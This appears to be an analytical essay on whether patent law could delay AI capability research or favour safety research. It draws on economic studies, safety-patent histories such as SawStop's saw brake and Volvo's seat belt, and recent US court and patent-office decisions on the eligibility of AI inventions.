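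The idea has a few other advantages. The holder doesn't have to persuade a legislature, and in the United States nobody loses a patent just for failing to use it. Large technology companies often avoid suing each other because the other side could countersue over its own patents, but a holder with no products has nothing to be sued over. A patent also binds every lab in the country, whether or not the lab agrees with the holder.

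In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47% if every lab slowed down enough to finish 12 months later. If a patent almost stopped one lab's capability research but didn't restrict the other two, those two would reduce the share of compute they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. To get the larger reduction, a patent would need to cover something that all the leading labs use and can't easily replace.

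This is hard, because labs can invent around a patent. Google has a patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, but a commenter in *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly* understands it to cover only transformers with both an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. On that reading, the patent doesn't cover GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that has only a decoder. The method that labs switch to may also be more dangerous than the one the patent blocks, as with the chemistry tutor.

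The patent holder also has to find out that a lab is using the method. A commenter on *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines* who has several software patents points out that a patent on a form of learning is useless if OpenAI uses it without saying so. The commenter thinks most of the things worth blocking for safety reasons are hard to see from outside.

The most serious objection may be that the plan could speed AI up through disclosure. Somebody has to work out a dangerous method before it can be patented, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. If the labs would otherwise have needed three years to find the method, any lab that the patent doesn't bind gets it 18 months early. American law lets applicants keep an application secret until the patent is granted, but only if they give up foreign patents on the invention.

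Those foreign patents matter because an American patent has no force against a lab training its models in China. The activist could apply in every country with a serious AI industry, but that would be expensive, and enforcement would still depend on each country's courts obstructing its own companies. A government that wanted the technology badly enough could ignore the patent. The US government can already use any patented invention without the owner's permission, as long as it pays reasonable compensation.

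Universities might also be able to continue, since many countries exempt research from patent claims. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* accepts that this would make patents fairly useless against mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules), because that research is mostly academic. It expects patents to have more effect on methods with industry backing, such as FlashAttention, which makes transformers faster.

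For people who want to delay AI, patent expiry seems less of a problem than slow courts. A patent filed in 2026 would last until 2046, and many of these people are worried about the next few years. A lawsuit can take several years, during which the lab being sued may keep using the method and ask the patent office to cancel the patent. Even if the patent holder wins, the court may not order the lab to stop. American courts haven't issued such orders automatically since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, and an owner with no product of its own often gets only money. A lab that expects to make billions from advanced AI could decide to pay the damages and keep using the method.

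The plan therefore looks poor for training methods, which are easy to hide and often easy to vary. It might work better for chips or the machines that make them, because companies sell these openly and buyers can take them apart. But if the holder of a hardware patent refused to license it, this would also hold back safety researchers who need the same chips. If the holder accepted a fee instead, the outcome would again depend on whether θ is above α/β.

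## Have patent rules changed the direction of research in other fields?

Most of the effects described so far are predictions from models, many of which use made-up numbers. Evidence about how real inventors respond to patents comes mainly from other fields, above all medicine.

Evidence on this question is scarce because patent law usually changes for a whole country and every industry at once, which leaves little to compare. Studies of national reforms by Josh Lerner (2002) and by Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter (2001) found little or no increase in research. *Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is probably because one country's law has a fairly small effect on inventors who sell all over the world. Other economists have instead compared industries, diseases, drugs and judges.

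### Inventions at the world's fairs

In the mid-19th century, a few European countries had no patent law. Patenting abroad was extremely expensive, so the law at home mattered more to inventors than it does now. Moser (2005), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, compared countries with and without patent laws using the catalogues of the world's fairs in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. The catalogues include unpatented inventions, which patent records miss. The published article covers close to 15,000 innovations. An earlier version, Moser (2003), counted 32,952 and is the source of the figures below.

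Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the number of inventions. Switzerland had no patent law in 1851 but sent the second-most exhibits per person of any country, and countries without patent laws won more than their share of medals.

But people in countries without patent laws invented different things. About a quarter of these countries' 1851 exhibits were scientific instruments, compared with at most a seventh elsewhere, and a smaller share were machinery. The Netherlands abolished its patent system in 1869, and the share of Dutch exhibits in food processing rose from 11% to 37%.

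The likely explanation is secrecy, which worked well for instruments and food. A food manufacturer could sell the product without revealing the recipe, but a rival could buy a machine and take it apart. Inventors had patented about 10% of the instruments at the 1851 fair, compared with nearly 40% of the manufacturing machinery. Without patents, inventors seem to have moved toward things they could protect in other ways.

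Moser's earlier version also has a model in which patent length affects the direction of research, even though the law treats every industry alike. As a made-up example, suppose a chemical invention earns 10 in its first year and half as much each year after that, while a machine earns 6 and loses only 10% a year. With a two-year patent, the chemical earns 15 and the machine 11.4. With a five-year patent, the chemical earns 19.4 and the machine 24.6. Longer patents therefore favour inventions that stay useful for longer, though this probably matters little in AI, where methods quickly become outdated.

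The study's main weakness is that it has only three countries without patents, and only two of them at each fair. Switzerland, Denmark and the Netherlands might have specialized in instruments or food for other reasons. The Dutch comparison is more convincing because it follows one country over time, but the two fairs were 25 years apart and on different continents, and Dutch firms may have chosen to send different things to Philadelphia.

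The finding on the number of inventions is also open to question. Donges and Selgert (2022) used the same kind of data for 19th-century Germany, where patent laws varied by region, and found more exhibits after the adoption of Prussia's patent law. But they attribute the increase to more competition and a freer spread of knowledge, so it gives little support to broader patents.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

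Drug companies usually patent a drug before they start testing it on patients, so a drug that needs longer trials has less of its patent left when it reaches the market. For example, a trial of a treatment for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while one for early prostate cancer took 18, because the patients lived much longer. Ignoring any extension, a patent filed on the day each trial began would have 17 years left at the end of the first trial and 2 at the end of the second. A private company paid for the shorter trial and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the longer one.

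In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) looked for the same pattern in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011, matching the trials to data on how long patients survived.

| Patients | Five-year survival | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned | Very low | Over 17,000 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer is still in one place | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
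| No cancer yet (prevention) | Not applicable | Fewer than 500 |

This pattern alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because scientists might have fewer good ideas for treating early cancers, and society also benefits from getting a drug sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore ran two further tests.

The first test used blood cancers such as leukaemia, for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as blood-cell counts that researchers can observe long before they know who survived. Trials for these cancers can therefore be short even if patients live a long time. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research, which suggests that the length of trials was what reduced research on other cancers with longer survival.

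The second test compared companies with public funders. Both ran fewer trials when survival was longer, but the drop was significantly larger for companies. Regulators had approved only six drugs to prevent cancer, and all relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because companies avoid long trials. They can't say how much of this loss is due to patents, since companies might also avoid long trials because their managers are too impatient. Starting the patent clock when a drug goes on sale would fix only the patent problem.

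### New uses for old drugs

*Missing Markets for Innovation*, by the same three authors and Maya Durvasula, comes closer to isolating the effect of patents. One of its examples is metformin, a diabetes drug that has been available in cheap generic versions since 2002. Researchers later found hints that it might also treat or prevent cancer, but no company wanted to pay for a proper trial. A company could probably have patented the new use, but doctors could still have prescribed the generic version for cancer. To enforce the patent, the company would have had to find and sue patients, who were its own potential customers.

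A patent on a new use for a drug is easy to enforce while one company sells the drug and profits from every use of it, but the patent is almost worthless once generics arrive. Budish and colleagues used this change to study 990 drugs approved in the United States between 1985 and 2014. Regulators approved 511 new uses for these drugs, about 95% of them before the original company lost its exclusive position. The share of drugs gaining a new use each year fell from 7% ten years before that loss to close to zero after it.

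Companies might have run out of ideas by then, or hurried to finish everything in time. Two results count against this:

- Drugs that happened to have longer protection gained more new uses, about 0.02 more for each extra year.
- In the year protection ended, approvals involving pills that combine the old drug with another one more than doubled. Companies can still protect these combinations, so they seem to have moved their research to where patents worked.

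In the paper's model, a broader patent would not have helped. A company compares the cost of an invention with the yearly profit from it multiplied by the number of years the company expects to be free of imitators. If the company relies on a patent, that number depends on the chance that the invention qualifies for one and the chance that the company can enforce it. If either chance is zero, the expected time is zero too, however long or broad the patent is. Unless the company can keep the invention secret, nobody has a commercial reason to develop it. Budish and colleagues call this a missing market.

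They estimate that enforceable rights lasting another 5 to 20 years would have produced 200 to 800 more new uses since 1962, worth $2.5 trillion to $10 trillion. The dollar figures are very rough because they assume each new use is worth $500 million a year.

The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it measures official approvals better than it measures research. A company has little reason to seek approval for a new use once generics are on sale, even if somebody has done the research. Clinical trials became less common but did not stop, and the number of publicly funded papers barely changed. The estimate of 0.02 also depends on the assumption that drugs with long trials have as many potential new uses as drugs with short ones.

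### Genes and cancelled patents

Patents can also affect who builds on an invention, though two studies of human genes reached different conclusions about this. Celera, a private company, sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did and sold access to its data under restrictive contracts. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2013) compared later research on these genes with research on genes that had always been public. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) reports that Williams's study and an earlier one on biomedical patents both found that property rights reduced follow-on research by roughly 20% to 40%. One concern about Williams's comparison is that the public project may have sequenced the most promising genes first.

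Bhaven Sampat and Williams, in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), studied gene patents themselves. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others. They found that the patents had no important effect on later research on average, though individual patents could still have blocked research.

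The results may differ because Celera used contracts rather than patents. Its contracts controlled access to the gene sequence itself, while a patent application makes the sequence public.

Galasso and Schankerman studied many more technologies, using patents whose validity came before the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and some judges cancel patents more readily than others, so whether a patent is cancelled depends partly on chance. Galasso and Schankerman used this chance variation to estimate the effect of cancellation, because cancelled and surviving patents probably cover different kinds of invention and a simple comparison between them would be misleading.

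One study measured follow-on research by how often later patents cited the original. Cancelling a patent increased these citations by about 50% on average, starting roughly two years after the decision. The delay suggests that new inventors were entering the field, since publicity from the case would have raised citations sooner.

For most patents, however, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. It was concentrated in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, with no effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The extra citations all went to patents owned by large firms and came from small firms, as the hold-up problem would predict.

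Patents that reach this court are unusually valuable, and citations are an imperfect measure of research. The study also can't show what would happen if inventors never expected a patent. The original invention already exists when a court cancels its patent, so the 50% figure leaves out any inventions that weaker patents would discourage.

### Privacy law and AI

The closest evidence on the direction of AI research concerns privacy regulation, not patent rules. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) studied the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018. The paper used patent applications only to measure what companies were inventing.

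One study sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data the technology needs, then compared applicants with more and less exposure to European markets. The more exposed applicants filed more patents on methods that reduce the need for data and fewer on methods that need a lot of it. Most of this change came from firms based in the EU. The law also appears to have reduced AI patenting in the EU overall and strengthened established companies.

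So a law can change the direction of AI patenting, and possibly of AI invention, within a few years. Companies may have kept their data-intensive methods secret instead of abandoning them. Using less data is also different from preventing serious harm, and a privacy law affects which products a company can sell, while a patent reform affects only who profits from them.

### What could carry over to AI

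Drugs suit the patent system unusually well because regulators know exactly what each drug contains, testing takes years, and copying is cheap. Most AI methods are hard to identify from outside and quick to test. In a 1986 survey of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which Budish and colleagues describe, drug companies said they would not have developed most of their inventions without patents. Makers of office equipment, probably the surveyed industry closest to computing, said patents made no difference.

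The estimates for drugs are modest, and they are therefore more likely to be too high for AI than too low. Doubling a drug's protection would increase its new uses by about 35% to 49%. If safety research responded as strongly and other research stayed the same, doubling the protection of safety inventions would raise safety's share of papers at the major machine-learning conferences from 8.3% to about 11% or 12%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because many of those papers come from academics who don't expect to profit from patents.

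Moser's finding that inventors move toward what they can protect seems more likely to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to drugs. An AI company can keep a better training method secret on its own servers, but a safety method may be harder to hide if outsiders need to inspect it before they trust it. In that case, weak patents would favour capability research. Stronger patents might help safety research, but only if companies could enforce them.

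Some safety inventions may, like new uses for generic drugs, have no market. Suppose a small firm invents a test that reveals whether an AI model is deceiving its users. Regulators won't trust the test unless the firm publishes it, and then any lab can run it privately without paying. A broader patent would not help, because the firm would never know whom to sue. The firm might do better to keep one essential part of the test on its own servers and charge for access. Oil-refining companies once did something similar by designing their patented processes to need a catalyst that only they made.

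The cancer-trial result applies less directly to AI. Testing an AI method rarely takes so long that its patent expires, but impatient managers could still neglect safety research that becomes useful only when much more advanced systems exist. A good early measure of safety might help, as surrogate endpoints did for blood cancers, but a bad one would reward the wrong work. This is a real danger because many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability.

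Galasso and Schankerman's results for computers are the closest to AI, and they suggest that broad patents held by large companies could block small firms that make safety add-ons. But every patent in their study had an owner willing to defend it in court, while the big AI companies have mostly avoided suing each other. Celera may be the better comparison for outside safety researchers, who often need a company's permission to study its most advanced models. A change in patent breadth would not give them access.

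## What happened when safety inventions were patented?

Inventors have long patented safety devices. Some sued rivals who made similar ones, and others let everyone use their devices for free. The choice is difficult because a patent holder makes money by charging for the invention or keeping it from competitors, and both leave fewer people protected.

In the earlier example with five AI companies, a patent made a safety method worth developing, but the licence fee could deter a company from using it and leave outsiders unprotected. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), an article on rewarding AI companies for safety work, describes the same conflict for a lab that publishes an interpretability breakthrough that its competitors can then use for free.

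The four cases below had very different outcomes. They are well-known examples rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often patents on safety inventions help or hurt.

### SawStop's table-saw brake

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it. About 49,000 Americans a year need medical treatment after touching the blade, and about 9% of them lose a finger or part of one. These estimates come from *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a rule proposed by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

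SawStop, a small company, invented a table saw brake that runs an electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so the signal changes when a person touches the blade. The brake then stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. When the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission pushed an artificial finger into the blade, the cut was less than 3 mm deep. Saws with this kind of protection have been on sale in the United States since 2004.

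In 2003, SawStop's founders also petitioned the CPSC for a mandatory safety standard. To meet it, other manufacturers would have needed to license SawStop's technology or invent their own.

Bosch developed its own version, the REAXX, which used a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table. It protected the artificial finger about as well as SawStop's brake and left the blade intact. SawStop's customers had to replace the blade and a $95 cartridge each time the brake fired. In July 2015, SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents.

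The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Certain Table Saws Incorporating Active Injury Mitigation Technology and Components Thereof* (2019) reproduces the orders that followed. A judge found that Bosch had infringed two of the four patents still in dispute. In January 2017, the commission banned Bosch from importing the saw without a licence until the patents expired. The commission had to consider the public interest and decided that it did not prevent a ban. Woodworking Network, a trade publication, reported that the patents covered Bosch's saw even though the two saws work differently. So the patents were broad enough to block an alternative that was about as safe and cheaper to reset.

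SawStop's patents did not block every competing safety system. The Felder Group later introduced one that detects a hand before it touches the blade and uses electromagnets to pull the blade away. But Felder offers it only on its most expensive saw, which costs more than $25,000. Inventing around the patents may have been possible, but by 2023 it had not produced a cheap alternative for ordinary buyers.

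SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900 in 2023, while the cheapest ordinary saws cost less than $140. SawStop estimated in 2012 that its system added about $58 in materials and labour, so most of the price difference had other causes. SawStop's saws may be better in other ways, and the lack of competition probably also raised the price. ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule* reports that both cost and patents have limited the technology's use.

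The number of people going to emergency rooms with blade injuries stayed at roughly 30,000 a year from 2010 to 2021. Table saws last 10 to 24 years on average, so even a popular invention would reduce injuries slowly. Still, a brake that had been on sale since 2004 had not visibly reduced them by 2021.

### The rule that might have freed a patent

The CPSC proposed a mandatory standard in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023. Under the proposal, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 mm into an artificial finger moving at one metre per second, and manufacturers could use any technology that met this limit. The CPSC estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

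These costs exclude licence fees, because a fee moves money from one company to another without using up resources. But fees can still raise prices and lead people to keep their old saws. The CPSC could not estimate how high the fees would be, and it had no power to license patents or control prices.

Several businesses and a government advocate for small firms objected that the rule would effectively create a monopoly. The CPSC replied that competing technologies existed and that a mandate would encourage more of them. It also proposed giving manufacturers 36 months to comply, instead of the usual maximum of 180 days, partly because a single supplier dominated the technology. It still expected small manufacturers to leave the American market if they could not get a licence on acceptable terms.

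In February 2024, SawStop offered to give up one of its patents, but only once a rule requiring the technology on all table saws took effect. Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024) reports that SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents of the rule had called this patent their main obstacle. Industry Today's *SawStop To Dedicate Key Patent for Table Saw Safety* quotes Howard as saying that the rule was probably many years from taking effect. SawStop could keep charging for the patent until then, and the rule would have created a lot of new demand for its expertise.

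The condition was never met. In August 2025, the CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, announced that the agency would drop the rule and several others. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"* quotes his statement that rules that raise costs unnecessarily or reduce competition were no longer priorities. The CPSC formally withdrew the rule on September 29 (Federal Register, 2025) and would have to publish a new proposal to revive it.

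It is hard to say whether the patents did more good than harm. SawStop puts the brake on every saw it sells, and the brake sets the company apart. Without patents, a larger company could have copied it, and the founders might not have started SawStop. But once the brake existed, the patents kept a good rival product off the market and gave opponents an argument against requiring this kind of protection.

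### Pollution controls on American cars

If companies share their inventions for free, they avoid licence fees but gain little by inventing. The US government made roughly this complaint about American carmakers, which had agreed in 1955 to license their pollution-control patents to each other.

In January 1969, the Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* records that the department accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from other inventors. According to The Pop History Dig, the government claimed that the conspiracy had begun in 1953 and had delayed the devices.

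In the example with five AI companies, such an agreement could cause delay. Suppose the companies agree in advance to share all future safety methods for free. A company that develops the method would then spend 10 and gain 6, so none of them develops it. No company has to worry that waiting will put it behind, because its rivals have no reason to develop the method first.

The incentive was probably even weaker for pollution controls. Exhaust harms everyone who breathes it, so few drivers would have paid extra for a cleaner car. If one company had proved a device worked, regulators could also have required every carmaker to install it. A carmaker that expected this had some reason to keep quiet about its progress and hope its rivals did the same.

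The carmakers settled the case in October 1969 by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about pollution controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

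No court decided whether the accusation was true. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which revised the decree 13 years later, notes that there had been no trial and no finding on any issue of fact. Private plaintiffs also sued the carmakers, but *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* notes that they conceded the case did not involve proof of any specific delay. They also did not claim that the carmakers had stopped other companies from making the devices. An outside inventor could therefore have competed, but the main customers would have been the carmakers that had allegedly agreed not to compete for patents. The government's theory is plausible, but the case does not show how much research was lost.

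### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo is the usual example of a company that gave a safety invention away. In 1958, its engineer Nils Bohlin applied for a patent on a seat belt that crosses the chest and hips and that a driver can fasten with one hand. Volvo introduced the belt in 1959, at first only in cars for its home market. By 1963, every Volvo had belts in the front seats, according to *Nils Bohlin*, a profile by Lemelson-MIT, an MIT programme on invention.

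Volvo let other carmakers use its seatbelt design for free, though accounts differ on when. Arbel dates the decision to 1959, and Lemelson-MIT to around 1963. Berg (2022), in *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent*, says the American patent, which Bohlin received in July 1962, was open to everyone.

Volvo could afford to share its seat belt design because it earned its money from cars. It wasn't obvious that safety would help sell them. In 1956, Ford had offered seat belts for an extra $9 as part of a safety campaign, but the campaign failed to give it an advantage over its competitors. Arbel argues that Volvo's decision succeeded because safety helped make it one of the best-known car brands in the world. If so, Volvo benefited through its reputation, and other companies could copy the belt without taking away all of that benefit.

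The free patent probably helped the belt spread, but it is hard to say how much. Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* claims that "very soon" virtually every car in the world had one. This is the company's own account, and it makes adoption sound easier than it was. According to Arbel, American law did not require seat belts in new cars until nine years after Volvo introduced its belt, and wearing three-point belts took decades to become normal.

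Volvo also helped bring about the legal requirement. In 1967, Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which concluded that the belt reduced the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. Lemelson-MIT says this study helped persuade the United States and several other countries to require three-point belts in front seats. Carmakers had been free to copy the belt for several years by then, so if the free patent had been enough by itself, the laws would have made little difference. To separate the effect of the free patent from that of the laws, we would need to know how many new cars had the belt in each year before and after the laws.

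The free patent may have made the laws easier to pass. Governments could require the belt without forcing other carmakers to pay Volvo, so critics couldn't object that the law was creating a monopoly, as they did with table saws.

### The Eco-Patent Commons

In January 2008, several large multinational companies set up the Eco-Patent Commons, a collection of environmental patents that anyone could use for free. They eventually contributed 248 patents on 94 inventions. In *Innovation and diffusion of clean/green technology*, Hall and Helmers (2011) compared the donated patents with others in the same technologies or from the same companies to see why firms had taken part and whether the scheme could help inventions spread, and in 2013 they suggested that it could.

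The Eco-Patent Commons closed in 2016. In *Green Technology Diffusion*, Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2018) surveyed participants and analysed data, and concluded that the commons had not increased the spread of the donated inventions and had suffered from structural problems. The study could have missed some use, because free patents have no licence payments to count, but a large effect would have been hard to miss.

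The failure has several possible causes. A free licence helps only if a fee or the threat of a lawsuit was keeping people from using the invention. Companies also give up the least by donating patents that nobody wants to license, so the donated inventions may have been less useful than average. Other firms might have needed engineering advice as well as permission. A company that would save nothing by polluting less also has little reason to install even a free device.

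### Why the results differed

| Case | Would buyers pay for safety? | Was there a legal mandate? | What did companies share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-saw brake | Some did, at high prices | Regulators proposed one, then withdrew it | Nothing, though SawStop made a conditional offer |
| Pollution controls | Probably very little | The complaint did not depend on one | Patents and, allegedly, future research |
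| Seat belt | Not much for Ford, more for Volvo | Yes, several years later | An existing invention |
| Eco-Patent Commons | Probably little for many inventions | Not as part of the scheme | Existing patents |

Volvo's gift and the carmakers' agreement both made patents available to competitors, but only the agreement covered work that nobody had done yet. In the five-company example, if the inventor gives away a finished method, all five companies can use it, and the 10 it cost is already spent. If the companies promise to share before doing the research, they may never develop the method. This distinction weakens if companies come to expect that they will have to give away every safety invention, because each gift then discourages research on the next invention.

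A law requiring every company to use a patented method raises the price the patent holder can charge. Without that law, each of the four rivals would pay up to 6 for the method. Under the law, a rival would pay up to the profit it makes by staying in business. If that profit is 50 for each rival, the patent holder could collect 200 in total, although the method is worth only 100 to society. At a fee of 50, a rival with a profit of 20 would have to close.

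But a mandate can also fund research that a patent alone cannot. In the earlier example, a worthwhile method cost 40 to develop, but the patent holder could earn at most 30 from it. With a mandate and a licence fee of 9, the inventor would collect 36 from its rivals and save 6 itself, or 42 in total. Each rival would lose 3 overall, and the outsiders would be protected. The CPSC could have required a brake on every saw but had no power to set the licence fee.

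Demand from buyers is harder to judge. The CPSC estimated that a brake would prevent about $3,150 in injury costs over the life of a small table saw, at a cost of about $340 to $1,210 before licence fees. Yet most people bought saws without one. They may have trusted themselves to be careful, or put a lower value on pain and suffering than the CPSC, which based its estimate on jury awards. But nobody sold a brake at that price, since the cheapest saw with one cost $900. The patents may therefore have made demand look lower than it was.

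People who buy a safer table saw protect their own fingers. If an AI accident mostly hurts people who never bought the product, the developer is more like a carmaker deciding whether to reduce smog. A free licence would remove one obstacle to using a safety method, but it would not give the developer a reason to accept a slower or more expensive product.

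## Do patents protect AI methods well enough for patent policy to matter?

An AI company may never learn that a rival is using its method, because it can't inspect the rival's training run the way SawStop could buy one of Bosch's saws, take it apart and compare it with its own patents. The company also needs a patent office to grant the patent and a court to uphold it, preferably before the method is out of date. If these conditions are rarely met, a change in patent breadth won't much affect what AI researchers work on.

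### Which AI methods qualify in the United States

American courts refuse patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and they count mathematics as an abstract idea. Nearly every AI method is mathematics carried out by a computer, so its inventor has to show that the patent covers more than the mathematics and the use of a computer to perform it.

The current test comes mainly from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), in which the Supreme Court rejected patents on using a computer as a go-between in financial trades to protect each side in case the other failed to pay. The test has two steps, as Martin explains in *PERA-Phrasing The Judicially Created Patent Eligibility Doctrine*. A court first asks whether the claim is directed to something in an excluded category. If it is, the court asks whether the claim adds an "inventive concept", something that makes it significantly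 more than a patent on the excluded thing itself. Critics complain that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, often just repeats the first step in the second, so fewer patents survive.

The Federal Circuit first applied this test to machine learning in April 2025, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes television stations show in each area. The court ruled that using generic machine learning in a particular setting isn't eligible for a patent unless the patent claims a specific improvement to the machine learning itself (Cleary Gottlieb, *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, 2025).

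Recentive might not have done better by claiming a new algorithm. Crouch (2025), in *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas*, quotes Recentive's lawyer telling the court that such a claim would have created another problem, because the court could have said that the company was trying to patent the mathematics. The court didn't decide whether a new machine-learning algorithm would be eligible for a patent.

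Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026) describes two later decisions. In *Dental Monitoring v. Align Technology* (July 2026), the patents covered using deep learning to analyse images of teeth, and some claims required training on more than 1,000 images. The Federal Circuit said this requirement wasn't enough, because training on a particular kind of data is a normal part of machine learning.

This could be a problem for safety inventions, many of which apply a familiar technique to new data. Suppose a company collects 50,000 attempts to trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice and trains an ordinary classifier to block them. Most of the work went into collecting the data, and a patent on the classifier would look weak after *Dental Monitoring*. A new algorithm that halves the cost of training would probably have a better chance of protection, since it changes the machine learning itself.

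The other decision, *Columbia University v. Gen Digital* (March 2026), concerned patents on detecting malware. A jury had awarded Columbia $185 million in 2022. On appeal, Columbia argued that its method improved on older ones partly by running only selected parts of a suspicious program in a simulated computer. But the claims didn't require this, so the Federal Circuit held that they failed the first step of the test and sent the case back for the second step.

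*Columbia* also affects how broad AI patents can be. To be reasonably sure of surviving in court, a claim has to include the steps that produce the improvement, and each extra step gives rivals another way to avoid infringing. This requirement limits how much protection AI inventors could gain from a reform of patent breadth, unless the reform also changes eligibility.

### DeepMind's training method

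The patent office has been more open to AI patents than the Federal Circuit. Its main decision on AI, *Ex parte Desjardins*, concerned an application from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (Mondaq, *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters Patent Eligibility For AI Related Inventions*). A model trained on a second task often loses much of what it learned from the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method adjusts the numbers inside the model to suit the second task while protecting its performance on the first.

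The office's appeal board rejected the application as a mathematical calculation. In September 2025, a panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, reversed the rejection. Kim (2025) explains the panel's reasoning to patent examiners in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*. The panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics but found that, taken as a whole, they improved how the model works by letting it keep its earlier knowledge, use less storage and be part of a simpler system. The office then made the decision precedential, so examiners and later panels have to take it into account.

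DeepMind still didn't get its patent. Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Director Signals Support for AI Patent Eligibility* notes that the claims remained rejected as obvious given what was already known. Squires wrote that the usual limits on AI patents should be obviousness, novelty and adequate disclosure rather than eligibility.

A safety method could benefit from *Desjardins* too. For example, further training can make a model forget to refuse dangerous requests. An inventor who fixed this could argue that the problem is catastrophic forgetting and that the fix improves how the model works. Kim's memo also lists virus scanning and the detection of suspicious network activity among the inventions that courts have accepted. These examples could help someone who wants to patent a monitor for AI agents, as long as the monitor does more than apply an ordinary classifier.

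### The position in late 2026

The patent office has changed its approach to AI several times since *Alice*. According to National Law Review's *Cause For Inventor Optimism For AI-Based Patent Applications After Recent USPTO Memoranda?* (2026), applicants could for some years overcome a rejection just by adding AI to a claim. Guidance issued in July 2024 ended this. Mondaq's *AI Patent Outlook For 2026* reports that the office became more lenient again in August 2025, telling examiners to reject a claim only if it was more likely than not to be ineligible. In April 2026 the office updated its advice on submitting declarations as evidence of eligibility (Rogitz, *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance*, 2026).

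Courts don't have to follow this guidance. Kiklis (2026, *USPTO-Fed. Circ. Split Complicates Machine Learning Patents*) writes that the office and the Federal Circuit give completely different answers about whether machine learning is eligible. A company could therefore get a patent with the help of *Desjardins* and lose it in court because of *Recentive*. The Supreme Court could settle the matter, but on 16 November 2026 it declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's eligibility decisions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*). Lawyers told Davis (2026, *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles*) that applicants' prospects at the patent office had improved, but that showing eligibility could still be hard even there.

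Congress is considering the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would replace the courts' exceptions to patent eligibility with its own list. According to Mondaq's *Is The 4th Time A Charm?*, a mathematical formula would be ineligible only if it wasn't part of a useful process or product. Most training methods would probably be eligible, although they would still have to be new and non-obvious to be patented. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, some witnesses said that uncertainty about eligibility was holding back AI, while others said that innovation was thriving without the bill. Davis (2026) reported in *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs* that several senators strongly supported the bill, but others seemed worried about healthcare costs.

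The bill does not distinguish between safety and capability, but it would exclude processes that are substantially economic, business or social. A procedure for deciding which of an AI agent's actions need a manager's approval might be excluded, even if it prevented many accidents.

The European Patent Office also refuses patents on mathematics and computer programs "as such", but it accepts methods that solve a technical problem. Its guidelines give the example of a heart monitor that uses a neural network to identify irregular heartbeats. They don't treat sorting documents by what the text says as a technical purpose, so a filter that reads a chatbot's answers and blocks the dangerous ones could be hard to patent. The UK Supreme Court moved to a similar approach in *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), a case about using a neural network to recommend music.

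### Finding out who is using a method

A company with a valid patent on a training method still has to find out that someone else is using it. A chatbot's answers may not reveal how it was trained, because a chatbot trained on human feedback can give similar answers to one trained on feedback from another AI. The patent owner can look for hints in research papers, job advertisements and the recollections of former employees. In an American lawsuit, it can demand the rival's internal records, but it needs plausible grounds to sue, and when a lot of money is at stake, a case often costs millions of dollars.

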